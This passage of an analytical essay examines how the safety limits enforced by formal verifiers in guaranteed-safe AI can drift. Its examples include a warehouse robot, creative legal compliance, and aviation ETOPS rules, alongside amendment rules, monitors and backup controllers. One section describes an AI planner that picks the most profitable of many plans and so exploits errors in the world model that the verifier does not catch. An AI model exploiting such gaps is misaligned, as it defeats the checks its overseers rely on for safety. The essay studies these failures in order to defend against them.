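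An operator who wants the extra earnings will compare these changes with real improvements and choose whichever is cheaper. Revising a figure may take an engineer an afternoon, which can cost less than fitting better brakes. Carmakers in the United States faced a similar choice under fuel-economy standards, which set a minimum average efficiency for the vehicles they made but gave them a bonus for vehicles that could run on ethanol blends as well as gasoline. In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, Anderson and Sallee (2011) reasoned that a profit-maximising carmaker will use this bonus until it costs as much, per unit of compliance, as making cars more efficient. The cost of using the loophole therefore reveals the marginal cost of complying with the standard. Anderson and Sallee wrote in an earlier version of the paper that regulators credited these vehicles with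 far better mileage than they actually achieved, so carmakers met the standard partly with fuel savings that existed only on paper.

### Complying with the letter

The carmakers could benefit from the loophole without changing the standard. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, studied this kind of behaviour among companies and their advisers, partly with Christopher Whelan. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to distinguish four responses to an unwelcome tax law. People may comply willingly, comply while complaining, or break the law. If they can afford good advice, they may also practise *creative compliance*, arranging their affairs to satisfy the words of the law while defeating its purpose. A hard constraint removes only the option of breaking the law, so creative compliance remains possible.

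One of her main examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. To avoid both tests, A and its bank each took half of the shares and appointed half of the directors. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A controlled every board decision and could still keep B's debts out of its own accounts.

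When legislators closed one gap in the law, advisers looked for the next. British employers avoided national insurance contributions, a payroll charge, by paying financial-sector staff partly in shares. The government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Some employers then paid in fine wine, which is easy to sell but isn't traded on such an exchange.

McBarnet found that creative compliance works especially well against detailed rules, whose words can serve as "recipes for avoidance". Advisers look for gaps, exemptions they can fit a client into, and rigid definitions and thresholds. A formal specification has the same kind of definitions and thresholds. Mitsch and colleagues see an advantage in a logical formula leaving no room for interpretation, whereas an informal rule against hitting obstacles might allow a collision when the alternative is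 worse. But without that room, the verifier has no grounds for refusing an arrangement that meets the formula while defeating its purpose.

Suppose the warehouse specification exempts "robot-only zones". A manager who has no authority over the specification paints a yellow line across the end of an aisle and puts up a sign. Staff still use the aisle as a short cut to the canteen. The text, the world model and the written definition of the scope are unchanged, but the robot now passes those people at 6 metres per second. British universities did something similar when the government proposed a tax on heating fuel. They left their boilers in the basement but sold them to separate companies, which could reclaim the tax on the fuel and sell the hot water back untaxed.

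British accounting regulators tried to stop such devices by moving from detailed rules to broad principles, such as a standard requiring companies to report the substance of a transaction and not just its legal form. That standard took nine years and four drafts, and companies asked for so much guidance that the guidance began to serve as a new set of rules. Legislators redefined a subsidiary based on who actually exercised control. Advisers responded with a joint venture that two companies owned equally, so each could claim that neither controlled it. A review panel could override literal compliance when accounts did not give a "true and fair view", but by 2001, according to McBarnet, it had never used that power against creative compliance.

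Broad principles are even harder to use with a verifier. A court can consider whether a scheme defeats the purpose of a law, but a verifier can only check a formula, so somebody must first turn the principle into a precise rule. People can still apply principles when they review the envelope, and a reviewer who walked down the aisle would soon notice the staff.

McBarnet's evidence is limited here because she studied devices that companies had already found, and did not measure how often the law worked as intended. She also stresses that creative compliance depends on attitude as well as wording, since somebody has to treat the law as raw material for avoidance. A company with a doubtful tax scheme can go ahead and argue about it later, and many such schemes succeed because nobody challenges them, but a verifier checks every action in advance. The operator cannot argue with the verifier,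 and has to change either the rules or the facts it receives.

### Why revisions may lean one way

A shadow price gives the operator a reason to seek changes to the limit, but reviewers could still refuse the bad ones and tighten limits as often as they loosen them. This is harder because the cost of a blocked action appears immediately in the log and the accounts, while nobody finds out when blocking an action has prevented an injury.

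Suppose the warehouse runs ten robots for 4,000 hours a year each. Raising the assumed braking to 2.5 brings in an extra $7 an hour for each robot, or about $280,000 a year for the warehouse. If the brakes have not changed, the extra danger arises only when somebody steps out between 3.00 and 3.40 metres ahead of a robot at full speed. Suppose this happens once in 400,000 robot-hours, or once in ten years at this warehouse. The warehouse then has about a 74% chance of going three years without a case. A manager who reviewed the change after three years would probably see a gain of about $840,000 and a clean safety record, much as they would if the new brake figure were correct.

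The review process can widen the safety envelope even if every revision is correct. In a hypothetical fleet, every robot really brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but because of honest mistakes by engineers, half the world models assume 1.5 and half assume 2.5. The average is right. The robots with the low figure earn only $113 an hour, so their operators complain, and the engineers check the brakes and correct the figure to 2. The robots with the high figure earn $129, so their operators have no reason to complain and the figure stays at 2.5. After the review, the average assumed braking is 2.25. Nobody has lied or lowered a standard, but the half of the fleet with the high figure still needs 3.40 metres to stop, and the cautious errors that used to balance the high figure in the average are gone.

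This bias comes from choosing which assumptions to check based on complaints. Testing every robot's brakes regularly, whether or not anyone had complained, would prevent it. The bias is harder to avoid when there is no such test, as for an estimate of how often people use an aisle.

Cook and Rasmussen's model of hospitals also gives some support to this case, because its accepted limit creeps outward in quiet periods. *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety* (Cook, 2015) later identified that limit with an organisation's rules, policies and regulations, which brings the model close to definition drift. Cook and Rasmussen also warned that if information systems make a hospital safer, the accepted limit may creep outward and offset the gain. They quote a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use every improvement to push the system back to its capacity. By that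 law, better brakes in the warehouse would soon lead to higher speeds.

Their account supports definition drift only in part, because the creep depends on crossing the limit without harm, which a hard constraint prevents. The constraint does give people another reason for confidence. A robot that earns as much as it can will run at its limit all day, and after a year without an accident, the limit may look generous. But nobody has learned what happens beyond the limit, so the case for moving it is weaker than it would be after a hundred harmless violations.

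Cook and Rasmussen also describe organisations whose accepted limits stay relatively fixed, including commercial aviation and nuclear power in the United States, and they acknowledge that there was little research on what moves such limits. A reviewer, such as a regulator, who is blamed for accidents but loses nothing when actions are refused may keep a limit that is far too strict. Reviewers are most likely to favour loosening the limit when they answer to the person who bears the losses from refused actions.

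### A price does not move a limit by itself

A defender of the hard constraint can accept the whole derivation and still deny that drift follows. The multiplier gives the gain from changing ρ, but the mathematics holds ρ fixed. Millions of people would pay to have a law changed, yet most laws stay as they are. The envelope moves only if someone with the power to amend it decides to do so.

*Optimization with an equality constraint* illustrates the point with a bribe. A law requires a firm to use equal amounts of two inputs, but the firm would earn more if it could use slightly more of one. A government inspector offers to overlook a small violation of size ε. The most the firm will pay is about ελ, the size of the violation times the shadow price λ. If the inspector refuses, or if a machine does the inspecting, the firm can't buy the violation but is still willing to pay for it.

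This objection is right that a positive shadow price alone is not enough to make the definition drift. There are still three reasons to expect that it will often lead to drift.

Nobody can safely abolish the power to amend the envelope. Suppose the warehouse freezes it permanently, and the robot's brakes then wear until they deliver 1.8 metres per second squared instead of 2. At the verified speed the robot now needs 3.19 metres to stop, but the frozen model still gives 3 metres. Somebody has to be able to lower the model's braking figure, and that person can also raise it unless the rules for amendment prevent that. Each repair, new sensor or change of layout is also a legitimate occasion to reopen the model, and operators will have changes to request.

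The people under pressure can often influence amendments too. Rasmussen mapped the conflicts behind several tanker and ferry accidents and found that shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and certify technical standards for ships. The owners and the societies worked together and did not keep legislators adequately informed. He also noted that regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, too long for fast-changing technology, so American law increasingly set general duties and left companies to work out the details. This lets people who know the work write the rules, which Rasmussen saw as a reason for the change, but it also makes safety one of several criteria in the company's ordinary decisions. A specification for an AI system would require the same kind of local knowledge, and its developers and customers have most of it.

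Finally, some routes need no power to amend. The manager with the yellow paint had none, and neither did the companies with orphan subsidiaries. *When Code Isn't Law*, a law article on how software designers respond to legal rules, treats the design of code as one of several ways interest groups reduce the burden of a law, alongside lobbying and tax avoidance. On that view, closing one route makes the others more attractive. A warehouse manager who cannot change the distance will try to change the braking figure, and will turn to the aisles if that is fixed too.

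The objection does show that whether the pressure moves into the definition depends on how hard the definition is to change. For the ten robots, a limit of 3.5 metres instead of 3 would be worth about $350,000 a year. If the operator can get that change by emailing a colleague, it will probably ask this week. If the change takes two years of hearings and independent brake tests, with a good chance of refusal, the operator may do better to spend the money on brakes that stop the robots sooner.

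## The view that it depends on who may change the specification

Whether the warehouse operator lobbies for a looser limit or buys better brakes depends on the *amendment rule*, which sets who may change the envelope, what evidence they need, and what vote or review the change must pass. The conditional view accepts that a verifier ends operating drift under any amendment rule, but holds that the gap between the written limit and the boundary of safe operation, *b* − ρ, depends on the rule. If one warehouse lets its site manager edit the assumed braking figure and another requires an independent brake test to change it, the two could have very different limits after ten years, even with the same robots, verifier and shadow price.

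Testing this view requires grading amendment rules in advance, then checking whether limits under stricter rules move less under similar pressure. If supporters called a rule weak only after its limit had drifted, the view would explain nothing. An amendment rule must also cover everything that shapes the envelope. The manager who painted a yellow line across the aisle changed no document, so a rule that protected only documents would not have applied.

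### Pressure above the operators

In Rasmussen's map of shipping conflicts, shipowners influenced the classification societies, even though these were separate organisations with their own engineers and looked like a check on the owners. An owner chooses which society certifies a ship and pays for the work, so a strict society can lose customers to a lenient one.

Underwriters, who insure ships, and national administrations, which regulate them, could also have resisted the owners, but Rasmussen found that competition neutralised both groups in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s. Presumably an insurer that demanded better maintenance risked losing business to one that did not, and an owner who disliked one country's rules could register the ship in another.

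A verifier on the bridge would not have removed this pressure. Even if software had kept a ferry in port until its stability met the society's standard, an owner who was losing money could still have pressed the society to lower the standard. The same weak market affected both the owner and the organisations meant to restrain the owner. The map covers only a few accidents, so it shows how such influence can work but not how common it is.

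AI developers currently write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and these differ substantially. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a lack of common minimums could lead to a race to the bottom.

### Who is meant to set an AI system's limit

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification for guaranteed-safe AI express society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. Such criteria can take the form of a *societal risk curve*, which gives the acceptable frequency of accidents of each size. For example, a society might accept an accident that kills at least one person once in ten years, but one that kills at least a hundred only once in 10,000 years.

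Engineers would still have to translate the curve into a speed or a distance. If the public decided how often a warehouse robot may injure someone, the stopping limit would depend on that decision and on estimates of how often people step into the robot's path. Anyone who could revise those estimates could loosen the limit without asking the public again. Collective deliberation also settles only the initial specification, not who may change it later.

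Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on how people could agree on specifications. In 2024 the programme that Ammann now directs offered £3.4 million for it, about 6% of its £59 million budget. Applicants could study how groups deliberate about acceptable risk, how to bargain over irreconcilable differences, or how to draw societal risk curves. The programme chose six teams, including one working on deliberative specifications, one using voting theory to combine people's safety preferences, and one studying AI systems that follow the law. The projects were due to start in March 2025 and run for up to 18 months. ARIA planned a further £1 million for studies of the programme's effects on society, with a call for proposals around late 2026.

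Some of this research has lost its most obvious user. The 2024 call asked for decision-making procedures that the organisation building the programme's AI components could write into its bylaws. ARIA never chose that organisation. Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, where people might have had to agree on an acceptable level of danger. Ammann's programme is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. Other organisations could still adopt the procedures, but the programme no longer plans the trial that would have shown whether they withstand commercial pressure.

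In May 2026 Ammann still listed the legitimacy of specifications as an open challenge. The aim is for them to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its software may help with amendments more directly than its social research does. Ammann wants the tools to keep every version of a specification, including abandoned ones, so that reviewers can see where a change came from. Such a record would show if a braking figure had risen every year, but somebody would still need the authority to lower it.

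### Five ways to restrict amendments

An organisation can separate the people who write the limit from those who benefit when it is loosened. For example, a site manager whose bonus depends on output would have no vote on the braking figure. The shipping case suggests that a separate organisation is not enough if the beneficiary can choose and pay it. Reviewers are better protected if they have fixed funding and the applicant cannot replace them. The disadvantage is that separation can exclude the people who know the aisles best, since they usually work there.

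A rule can also make a limit easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, any shift supervisor might be able to lower the robots' speed limit at once, while raising it requires a reviewer's approval. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves one in ten bad requests and the operator submits one bad request a month. The chance of at least one bad approval within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If two reviewers must agree and they make mistakes independently, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If both reviewers answer to the same manager, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add little protection.

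This asymmetry would counter the bias that arises when operators complain only about limits that are too strict. But a supervisor may hesitate to tighten a limit knowing that the change takes a year to reverse. The decision would be easier if the tighter limit lapsed unless a reviewer confirmed it.

Naming the evidence in advance prevents applicants from searching for data that favour their request. The warehouse could agree to raise the assumed braking to 2.5 metres per second squared only after 200 measured stops, on both worn and new brakes, have all reached that figure. Even then, at 95% confidence, up to about 1.5% of stops could fall short.

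Collecting such evidence from injury records would take far too long. In the earlier example, weak brakes mattered once in 400,000 robot-hours. To show with the same confidence that dangerous cases are rarer than that, the ten robots would have to run for about 1.2 million robot-hours without one, which would take 30 years. A useful test therefore has to measure something that happens more often than the accident and helps to cause it.

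A loosened limit could have an expiry date, returning to its old value after two years unless the operator renewed it with new data. But by then the operator may have signed contracts that depend on the higher speed, and reviewers may have come to treat renewal as a formality.

The remaining option is to give a veto to outsiders, especially people who bear the risk. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, work out the mathematics of such a veto. One of them, Markus Brill, leads the ARIA project on combining safety preferences. In their model, each voter ranks the options and marks those that are acceptable. Under a rule they call the disapproval veto core, a group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if no member accepts it and all members prefer more than a share

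1 − *s*/*n*

of the options to it. A quarter of the voters can therefore block roughly the quarter of the options they like least, however the others vote.

Suppose the warehouse considers ten stopping limits, from 3 to 7.5 metres in half-metre steps, and a hundred people vote. Twenty-five work on the floor, prefer shorter distances and accept nothing above 4 metres. The other 75 accept everything. A simple majority would approve all ten limits. Under the veto core, the floor workers can block a limit if they prefer more than 75% of the options to it, so they can block 7 and 7.5 metres but not 6.5.

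The operator could get around this veto by adding ten absurd options, from 8 to 12.5 metres. The workers could then block only the four loosest of the 20 options, all of them new, and 7.5 metres would pass. Dong and colleagues prove that it is hard to prevent added options from affecting the result for existing ones. Among rules that treat voters and equivalent options alike and never penalise an option for gaining approval, only a plain approval threshold judges each option independently of the rest, and a threshold cannot protect a minority as this veto does. The outsiders would therefore need some control over the list of options as well as a vote.

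### Who guards the amendment rule?

Critics of the conditional view can object that an amendment rule is only another written limit. An operator that cannot change the stopping distance will try to change the rule for amending it, and if a higher rule protects that one, the operator will try to change the higher rule. On this argument, the conditional view only postpones definition drift, because even the highest rule is open to pressure.

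Defenders reply that no level has to be perfectly safe. Each needs only to be slower and less exposed to the pressure than the level below. Suppose pressure pushes through an unjustified change to the limit *r* times a century, and each higher level gives way only a fraction *q* as often as the one beneath it. Even with infinitely many levels, the expected number of unjustified changes per century is

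*r*(1 + *q* + *q*² + …) = *r*/(1 − *q*)

With *r* = 4 and *q* = ¼, the total is 5.3, so the higher levels together add only 1.3 changes to the original four.

However, a change to the amendment rule can do more harm than a change to one limit, because it may allow many limits to change. If a change at each level does *k* times the harm of a change one level down, the total harm is proportional to *r*/(1 − *kq*). With *k* = 3 and *q* = 1/4, the total is four times the harm done at the lowest level alone. Once *kq* reaches 1, the sum has no upper bound and the critics are right. Real organisations have only a few levels and no constant *q*, but protection still has to increase faster than the damage from one level to the next.

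Longer time horizons may help provide that protection. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that organisations see a conflict between performance and safety partly because they measure performance over the short term, while safety results become visible only over the long term. Looking further ahead reduces the apparent conflict. A legislature or a standards body has no quarterly sales target, so it has less to gain than the warehouse manager from a quick amendment.

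The reply can fail, as shipping shows. The slump of the 1980s weakened several levels in the same years, so the higher levels were hardly less exposed than the lower ones. Competition between AI developers, or between the countries that host them, could put similar pressure on several levels at once. Slowness to change a limit can also keep a bad one in place, a problem Rasmussen saw in shipping legislation.

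### Telling a justified revision from drift

A strict amendment rule can still let a bad change through, so reviewers also need a way to judge each change. Its wording rarely helps, but they can look at three features of the process that produced it.

The first is whether the evidence concerns the hazard, as a brake test does, or the benefit, as a forecast of extra earnings does. The county's measurements on Mitchaw Road showed how fast people drove, which is only indirect evidence of how safe the road was. A clean accident record seems to concern the hazard but may be weak evidence about it. The warehouse would probably have gone three years without a dangerous case even with the wrong brake figure. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the evidence would probably have looked different if the change were unsafe.

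The procedure should also be able to tighten the limit. A good result in the brake test is more credible if a bad one would have lowered the assumed figure. A review that starts only when operators complain does not meet this requirement, even if every decision is correct.

Finally, reviewers should judge the total change from the original limit. In 1996, a reviewer of Alaska Airlines' greasing interval could have asked whether the airline would have accepted a jump from 350 hours to 2,550 in one decision, on the evidence it then had. Because the original number may have been a guess or suited older equipment, reviewers should compare the current risk with the level of risk that the original limit was meant to allow.

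These tests cannot prove that a limit is right. A company interested only in profit may happen to correct an overly cautious limit, and a careful review may approve a dangerous one. The tests also require a written record of reasons, which not every organisation keeps. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI developers' safety policies, concluded that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

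### A limit that regulators loosened repeatedly

The rule on how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport is a hard case for the three tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) originally required these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at their one-engine speed in still air. It then allowed longer and longer distances under a programme called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with twin-engine aircraft.

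| Year | Longest permitted diversion | Where or when it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 60 minutes | Twin-engine airliners in general |
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean |
| 1985 | 120 minutes, or 138 with a 15% allowance | Approved aircraft and airlines |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Approved aircraft and airlines |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific, when weather or airport conditions ruled out 180 |
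| 2007 | 240 minutes or more | Certain areas and routes |

The airlines had a great deal to gain. The 120-minute limit opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine aircraft, and the 180- and 207-minute limits opened Pacific routes (Chiles, Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which made the programme a formal regulation, describes "increasing pressure from the airline industry" for permission to fly farther.

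The main evidence nevertheless concerned the hazard. The FAA counted in-flight engine shutdowns and set the required rates in advance. It normally evaluated a combination of aircraft and engine only after about 250,000 engine-hours of service. The combination could qualify for 120 minutes with about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, but needed 0.02 or fewer for 180 minutes. An airline also normally needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft before flying at 120 minutes, and another 12 months at that level before moving to 180.

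Shutdowns are common enough to count. At a rate of 0.01, Defense Daily calculated, one happens about every 6,200 eight-hour flights. The failure of both engines for unrelated reasons is far too rare to measure directly, but a simple model can estimate it. Let λ be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, *T* the length of the flight in hours and *t* the length of the diversion. Either engine may fail first, and the other then has to last for *t* hours, so the chance of losing both is about

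2*T*λ × λ*t* = 2*T*λ²*t*

The risk of losing both engines is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate, so if engines fail half as often, an aircraft can fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk. For an eight-hour flight and the longest permitted diversion, the chance is about one in 12 million with a 120-minute limit and a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. It falls to about one in 52 million at 180 minutes and a rate of 0.02. By 2018 some Boeing 787s had permission for 330 minutes, and at a rate of 0.01 the chance is about one in 114 million.

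In this model, 330 minutes at a rate of 0.01 is about as risky as 60 minutes at 0.023. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, so typical engines were presumably worse. So the total change probably passes the comparison with the original limit, at least for independent engine failures. The extra flying distance has still used up some of the safety gained from better engines, as the law of stretched systems would predict.

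Reliable engines don't remove every danger of being far from an airport. The FAA put the rate of fires in cargo and baggage compartments at about one in 10 million flight hours. On an eight-hour flight, such a fire is about 40 times as likely as the double engine failure in the 180-minute case. Better engines don't reduce this hazard, and a longer diversion makes it worse unless something else changes. The rules therefore require the fire-suppression system to last 15 minutes longer than the permitted diversion.

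The limit may also have made engines safer. By 2007 shutdown rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, which the FAA credited to better designs and to intensive maintenance by manufacturers and airlines that wanted to keep their rates below the ETOPS maximum. In this case the limit's shadow price encouraged better engineering, because the rule for amending the limit allowed longer routes in return for measured reliability.

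### When the same procedure tightened the limit

The model assumes that the second engine is as reliable after the first has failed as it was before. In 2018 this assumption turned out to be wrong for certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that when one engine stops, the crew normally increases the thrust of the other and may keep it high throughout the diversion. At high thrust, and at certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow made some compressor blades vibrate at their resonant frequency, which could crack them and stop the remaining engine too.

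Boeing passed the manufacturer's findings to the FAA, which cut the permitted diversion time from 330 minutes to 140 (AINonline, *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s*, 2018). The order took effect on the day it was published, without prior public comment, whereas the 2007 rule took nearly seven years. Airlines had three days to revise their flight manuals. The FAA restricted more versions of the engine the following January (FAA, 2019). ETOPS therefore clearly passes the test of whether the procedure can tighten a limit as well as loosen it.

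Loosening the limit was not always as hard as the comparison makes it look, since the FAA had made several earlier extensions through advisory circulars and policy letters. It dropped the 138-minute allowance in 1988, then restored it in 1994 because it saw a need for a limit between 120 and 180 minutes. It introduced the 207-minute limit at the industry's request. Both reasons concern the benefit of a longer limit. However, the 207-minute limit applied in only one region, and only when normal 180-minute flights were impossible.

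With ETOPS, too, beneficiaries helped write the rule. The working group that drafted the 2007 version had more than 50 members, including representatives of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and groups that support the families of accident victims. The FAA proposed the group's draft largely unchanged. After public comments, the agency narrowed the rule's scope by exempting cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of it, partly because it could not justify the cost.

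Many commenters also wanted fewer events to count as shutdowns, or wanted a high rate to have milder consequences. They had a reasonable statistical point. A fleet of ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01. A fleet ten times as large could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate, and to investigate the causes first. This protects small airlines from bad luck, but it also gives the rate more weight in deciding whether an aircraft gains approval than in deciding whether an airline loses it.

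Over time the FAA changed what counted as enough evidence. For the Boeing 777, it created a way to approve a new aircraft without the usual years of service. The manufacturer had to show that the design avoided known faults in earlier aircraft, pass demanding tests and report problems through a special system. Airlines could also shorten their 12-month waiting periods with the FAA's agreement. Critics who make the regress objection would expect the rule for loosening the limit to be loosened in this way. The new evidence still concerned the hazard, so the change was not plainly drift, but the FAA now relied more on predictions and less on experience.

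The main extensions look more like justified revisions than drift, because they rested on a measurement that could have turned out unfavorably for the airlines, as well as on the lack of trouble after the previous extension. The Trent 1000 shows that even good evidence about the hazard can miss a danger that appears only during the emergency.

### The cost of leaving a limit alone

If loosening a limit is so risky, an organisation could refuse to do it. Twin-engine aircraft would then have had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport indefinitely, which would have kept them off many ocean routes even after their engines had become much more reliable. The 180-minute limit also lengthened some journeys. Chiles gives the example of a flight from Los Angeles to Tahiti that had to travel 240 nautical miles farther than the direct route.

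Freezing the old rules would also have preserved their gaps. They limited twin-engine aircraft but set few requirements for long flights with three or four engines, although those aircraft can also catch fire or lose cabin pressure. An aircraft that loses pressure has to descend, and it burns more fuel at lower altitude. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour route. If it lost pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight, it would not have enough fuel to reach its destination or return to its starting point. The old rules required enough oxygen for such an emergency but not the extra fuel. The 2007 rule required that fuel and extended most ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

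The surroundings also changed. The US military abandoned diversion airports in the Aleutians and the Pacific, while airlines began to fly more often over the Arctic. Nobody writing a specification in the 1960s could have anticipated either change. The first specifications for AI systems will probably be less complete than aviation rules were by then, because the people writing them have much less experience to draw on.

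An organisation could instead allow changes that tighten the limit but not changes that loosen it. The FAA could then still have restricted the Trent 1000 aircraft and required more fuel on long flights. But it could not have approved longer routes for twin-engine aircraft, however rarely their engines shut down, and manufacturers would have had less reason to build engines that fail half as often.

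## What happens when a system works at the edge of an imperfect model

An organisation that never amends its limit can still drift into harm, because the verifier checks each action against a model and no model is exact. The true margin is (*b* − ρ) + (ρ − *r*), and a hard constraint guarantees only that ρ − *r*, the distance between current operation and the written limit, never falls below zero. An operator who starts cautiously and finds over several months that faster settings earn more will bring that distance down to zero without breaking a rule or asking permission. The remaining margin is then *b* − ρ, the distance between the written limit and the real one, and nobody knows exactly how large it is or whether it is positive.

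A hard constraint therefore does stop the movement, but it stops it at the verified edge, where errors in the world model matter most.

### How the risk grows toward the edge

The warehouse robot has to be able to stop within 3 metres. Suppose the world model is right on average, but the robot's real stopping distance differs from the modelled one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 metres. If the modelled margin is *M*, the chance that the robot really needs more than 3 metres is

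*P* = Φ(−*M*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Modelled margin | Speed | Earnings per hour | Chance of a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m (3σ) | 2.26 m/s | $110 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 m (2σ) | 2.38 m/s | $114 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 m (1σ) | 2.49 m/s | $118 | 16% |
| None | 2.61 m/s | $122 | 50% |

Gaining the last $8 an hour raises the chance of a violation from 2.3% to 50%. The operator can see the $8 in the accounts, but the verifier accepts all four speeds and its log doesn't show the added risk.

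The meaning of the 50% depends on the kind of error. If a robot's brakes differ from the model by a fixed amount, there is a 50% chance that it overshoots on every stop from full speed. If the error varies with dust on the floor, the robot overshoots on about half of those stops.

### Picking the most profitable plan

An AI system may generate many plans and keep the most profitable one that the verifier accepts. This selection can increase the risk even if every plan has a reasonable margin.

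Suppose the world model leaves out the weight of the robot's load. The system proposes 30 plans, each with a modelled margin of 2σ, and their errors are independent. If earnings have nothing to do with weight, the chosen plan still has a 2.3% chance of a violation. But if heavier loads earn more and also take longer to stop, the most profitable plan is the one with the longest real stopping distance. It is safe only if all 30 are safe, so for *n* plans the chance of a violation is

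1 − 0.977ⁿ

That is about 50% for 30 plans and 90% for 100. This is an extreme case, because earnings usually follow the model's errors only loosely and similar plans share many of the same errors. But even in milder cases, a more capable planner that searches through more plans will find more of the model's mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from Goodhart's law that a specification for a strong planner may have to be highly accurate. Their remedy, a specification that the system can fully satisfy, does not help here because the planner comes across the errors while searching for earnings.

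### What the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ covers

One response is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee, as Dalrymple and colleagues do with their lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is 0.001, the bound falls to 50% after 693 steps and to 37% after 1,000. To keep it at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

The formula holds only if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that the model has been right until then. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, and not how errors cluster, they can guarantee no more than 1 − *n*ε, which is zero in this example. However, the 37% is only a lower bound, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

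ε also depends on where the system operates. Suppose the robot's errors vary independently from stop to stop, and count the model as wrong whenever the robot overshoots the limit. At a margin of 4σ, the robot has a 97% chance of making 1,000 hard stops without a violation. At 3σ, the chance is 26%. With no margin, it has about one chance in a thousand of making ten hard stops without a violation. An engineer who estimates ε while the robot is running slowly will therefore overstate the guarantee once the robot operates at the edge.

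### Margins, cautious models and monitors

The simplest remedy is to build the margin into the envelope. If the verifier enforces 2.2 metres instead of 3, the robot keeps a margin of 4σ however hard the operator pushes. It then earns $105 an hour, $17 less than before, and the shadow price of the limit rises from $19 to $25 per metre. The margin restores safety but gives the operator more reason to seek changes to the specification or the world model.

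A more refined approach replaces the model's single best guess with a range that should contain the true value. Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Formal methods researchers call this a *sound over-approximation*, because the model includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot.

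The robot's model could allow any braking power between 1.7 and 2.3 metres per second squared. The verifier would have to confirm that the robot stops in time at every value in that range, which permits a speed of 2.45 metres per second and earnings of $117. If the real braking power is within the range, braking errors cannot cause a violation even when the robot runs at the verified speed limit. The remaining danger is that the range is too narrow, since oil on the floor might reduce braking to 1.5. But a range wide enough to cover every spill could make the robot too slow to be worth running.

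Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The model would list ways each person might behave, and the verifier would have to check them all. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but if the list includes jumping out from behind a shelf half a metre ahead, the verifier will reject almost any useful speed.

Engineers can also monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a more cautious backup. The verifier checks at least two steps ahead that the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it could not, the backup takes over at the next step. The proof then has to cover only a short period, which gives model errors less time to build up.

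Monitoring works better when the system stays away from the edge. Suppose the robot's brakes have weakened from 2 to 1.7. At 2.38 metres per second, it stops in 2.85 metres, and the monitor detects the fault without any violation. At 2.61 metres per second, the same fault produces a stopping distance of 3.30 metres, so the first evidence of weak brakes may be an accident. Regular test stops in an empty aisle would reveal weak brakes safely, but a warehouse cannot test how people behave in an emergency this way.

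A safety guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can reveal when the model is wrong. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore went too far in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, was "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The same commenter raised a more serious objection, ridiculing the idea that over-approximations could be both sound and useful.

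### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson made a broader case against relying on such proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one of the two main critiques that Ammann answers. He argued that a proof applies to a simplified and uncertain model of the world, and that developers will not obtain strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had proved nothing about the physics of the landing, and a short circuit in the computer could still have ended the mission.

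Dickson also thought modellers would lack data about the starting state of the world, such as the condition of a patient's cells. He expected AI to help find proofs, but to help much less with models and specifications, which he considered harder problems. AI provers have improved enormously since then, but they don't supply the physical measurements a model needs, such as how quickly a robot's brakes can stop it.

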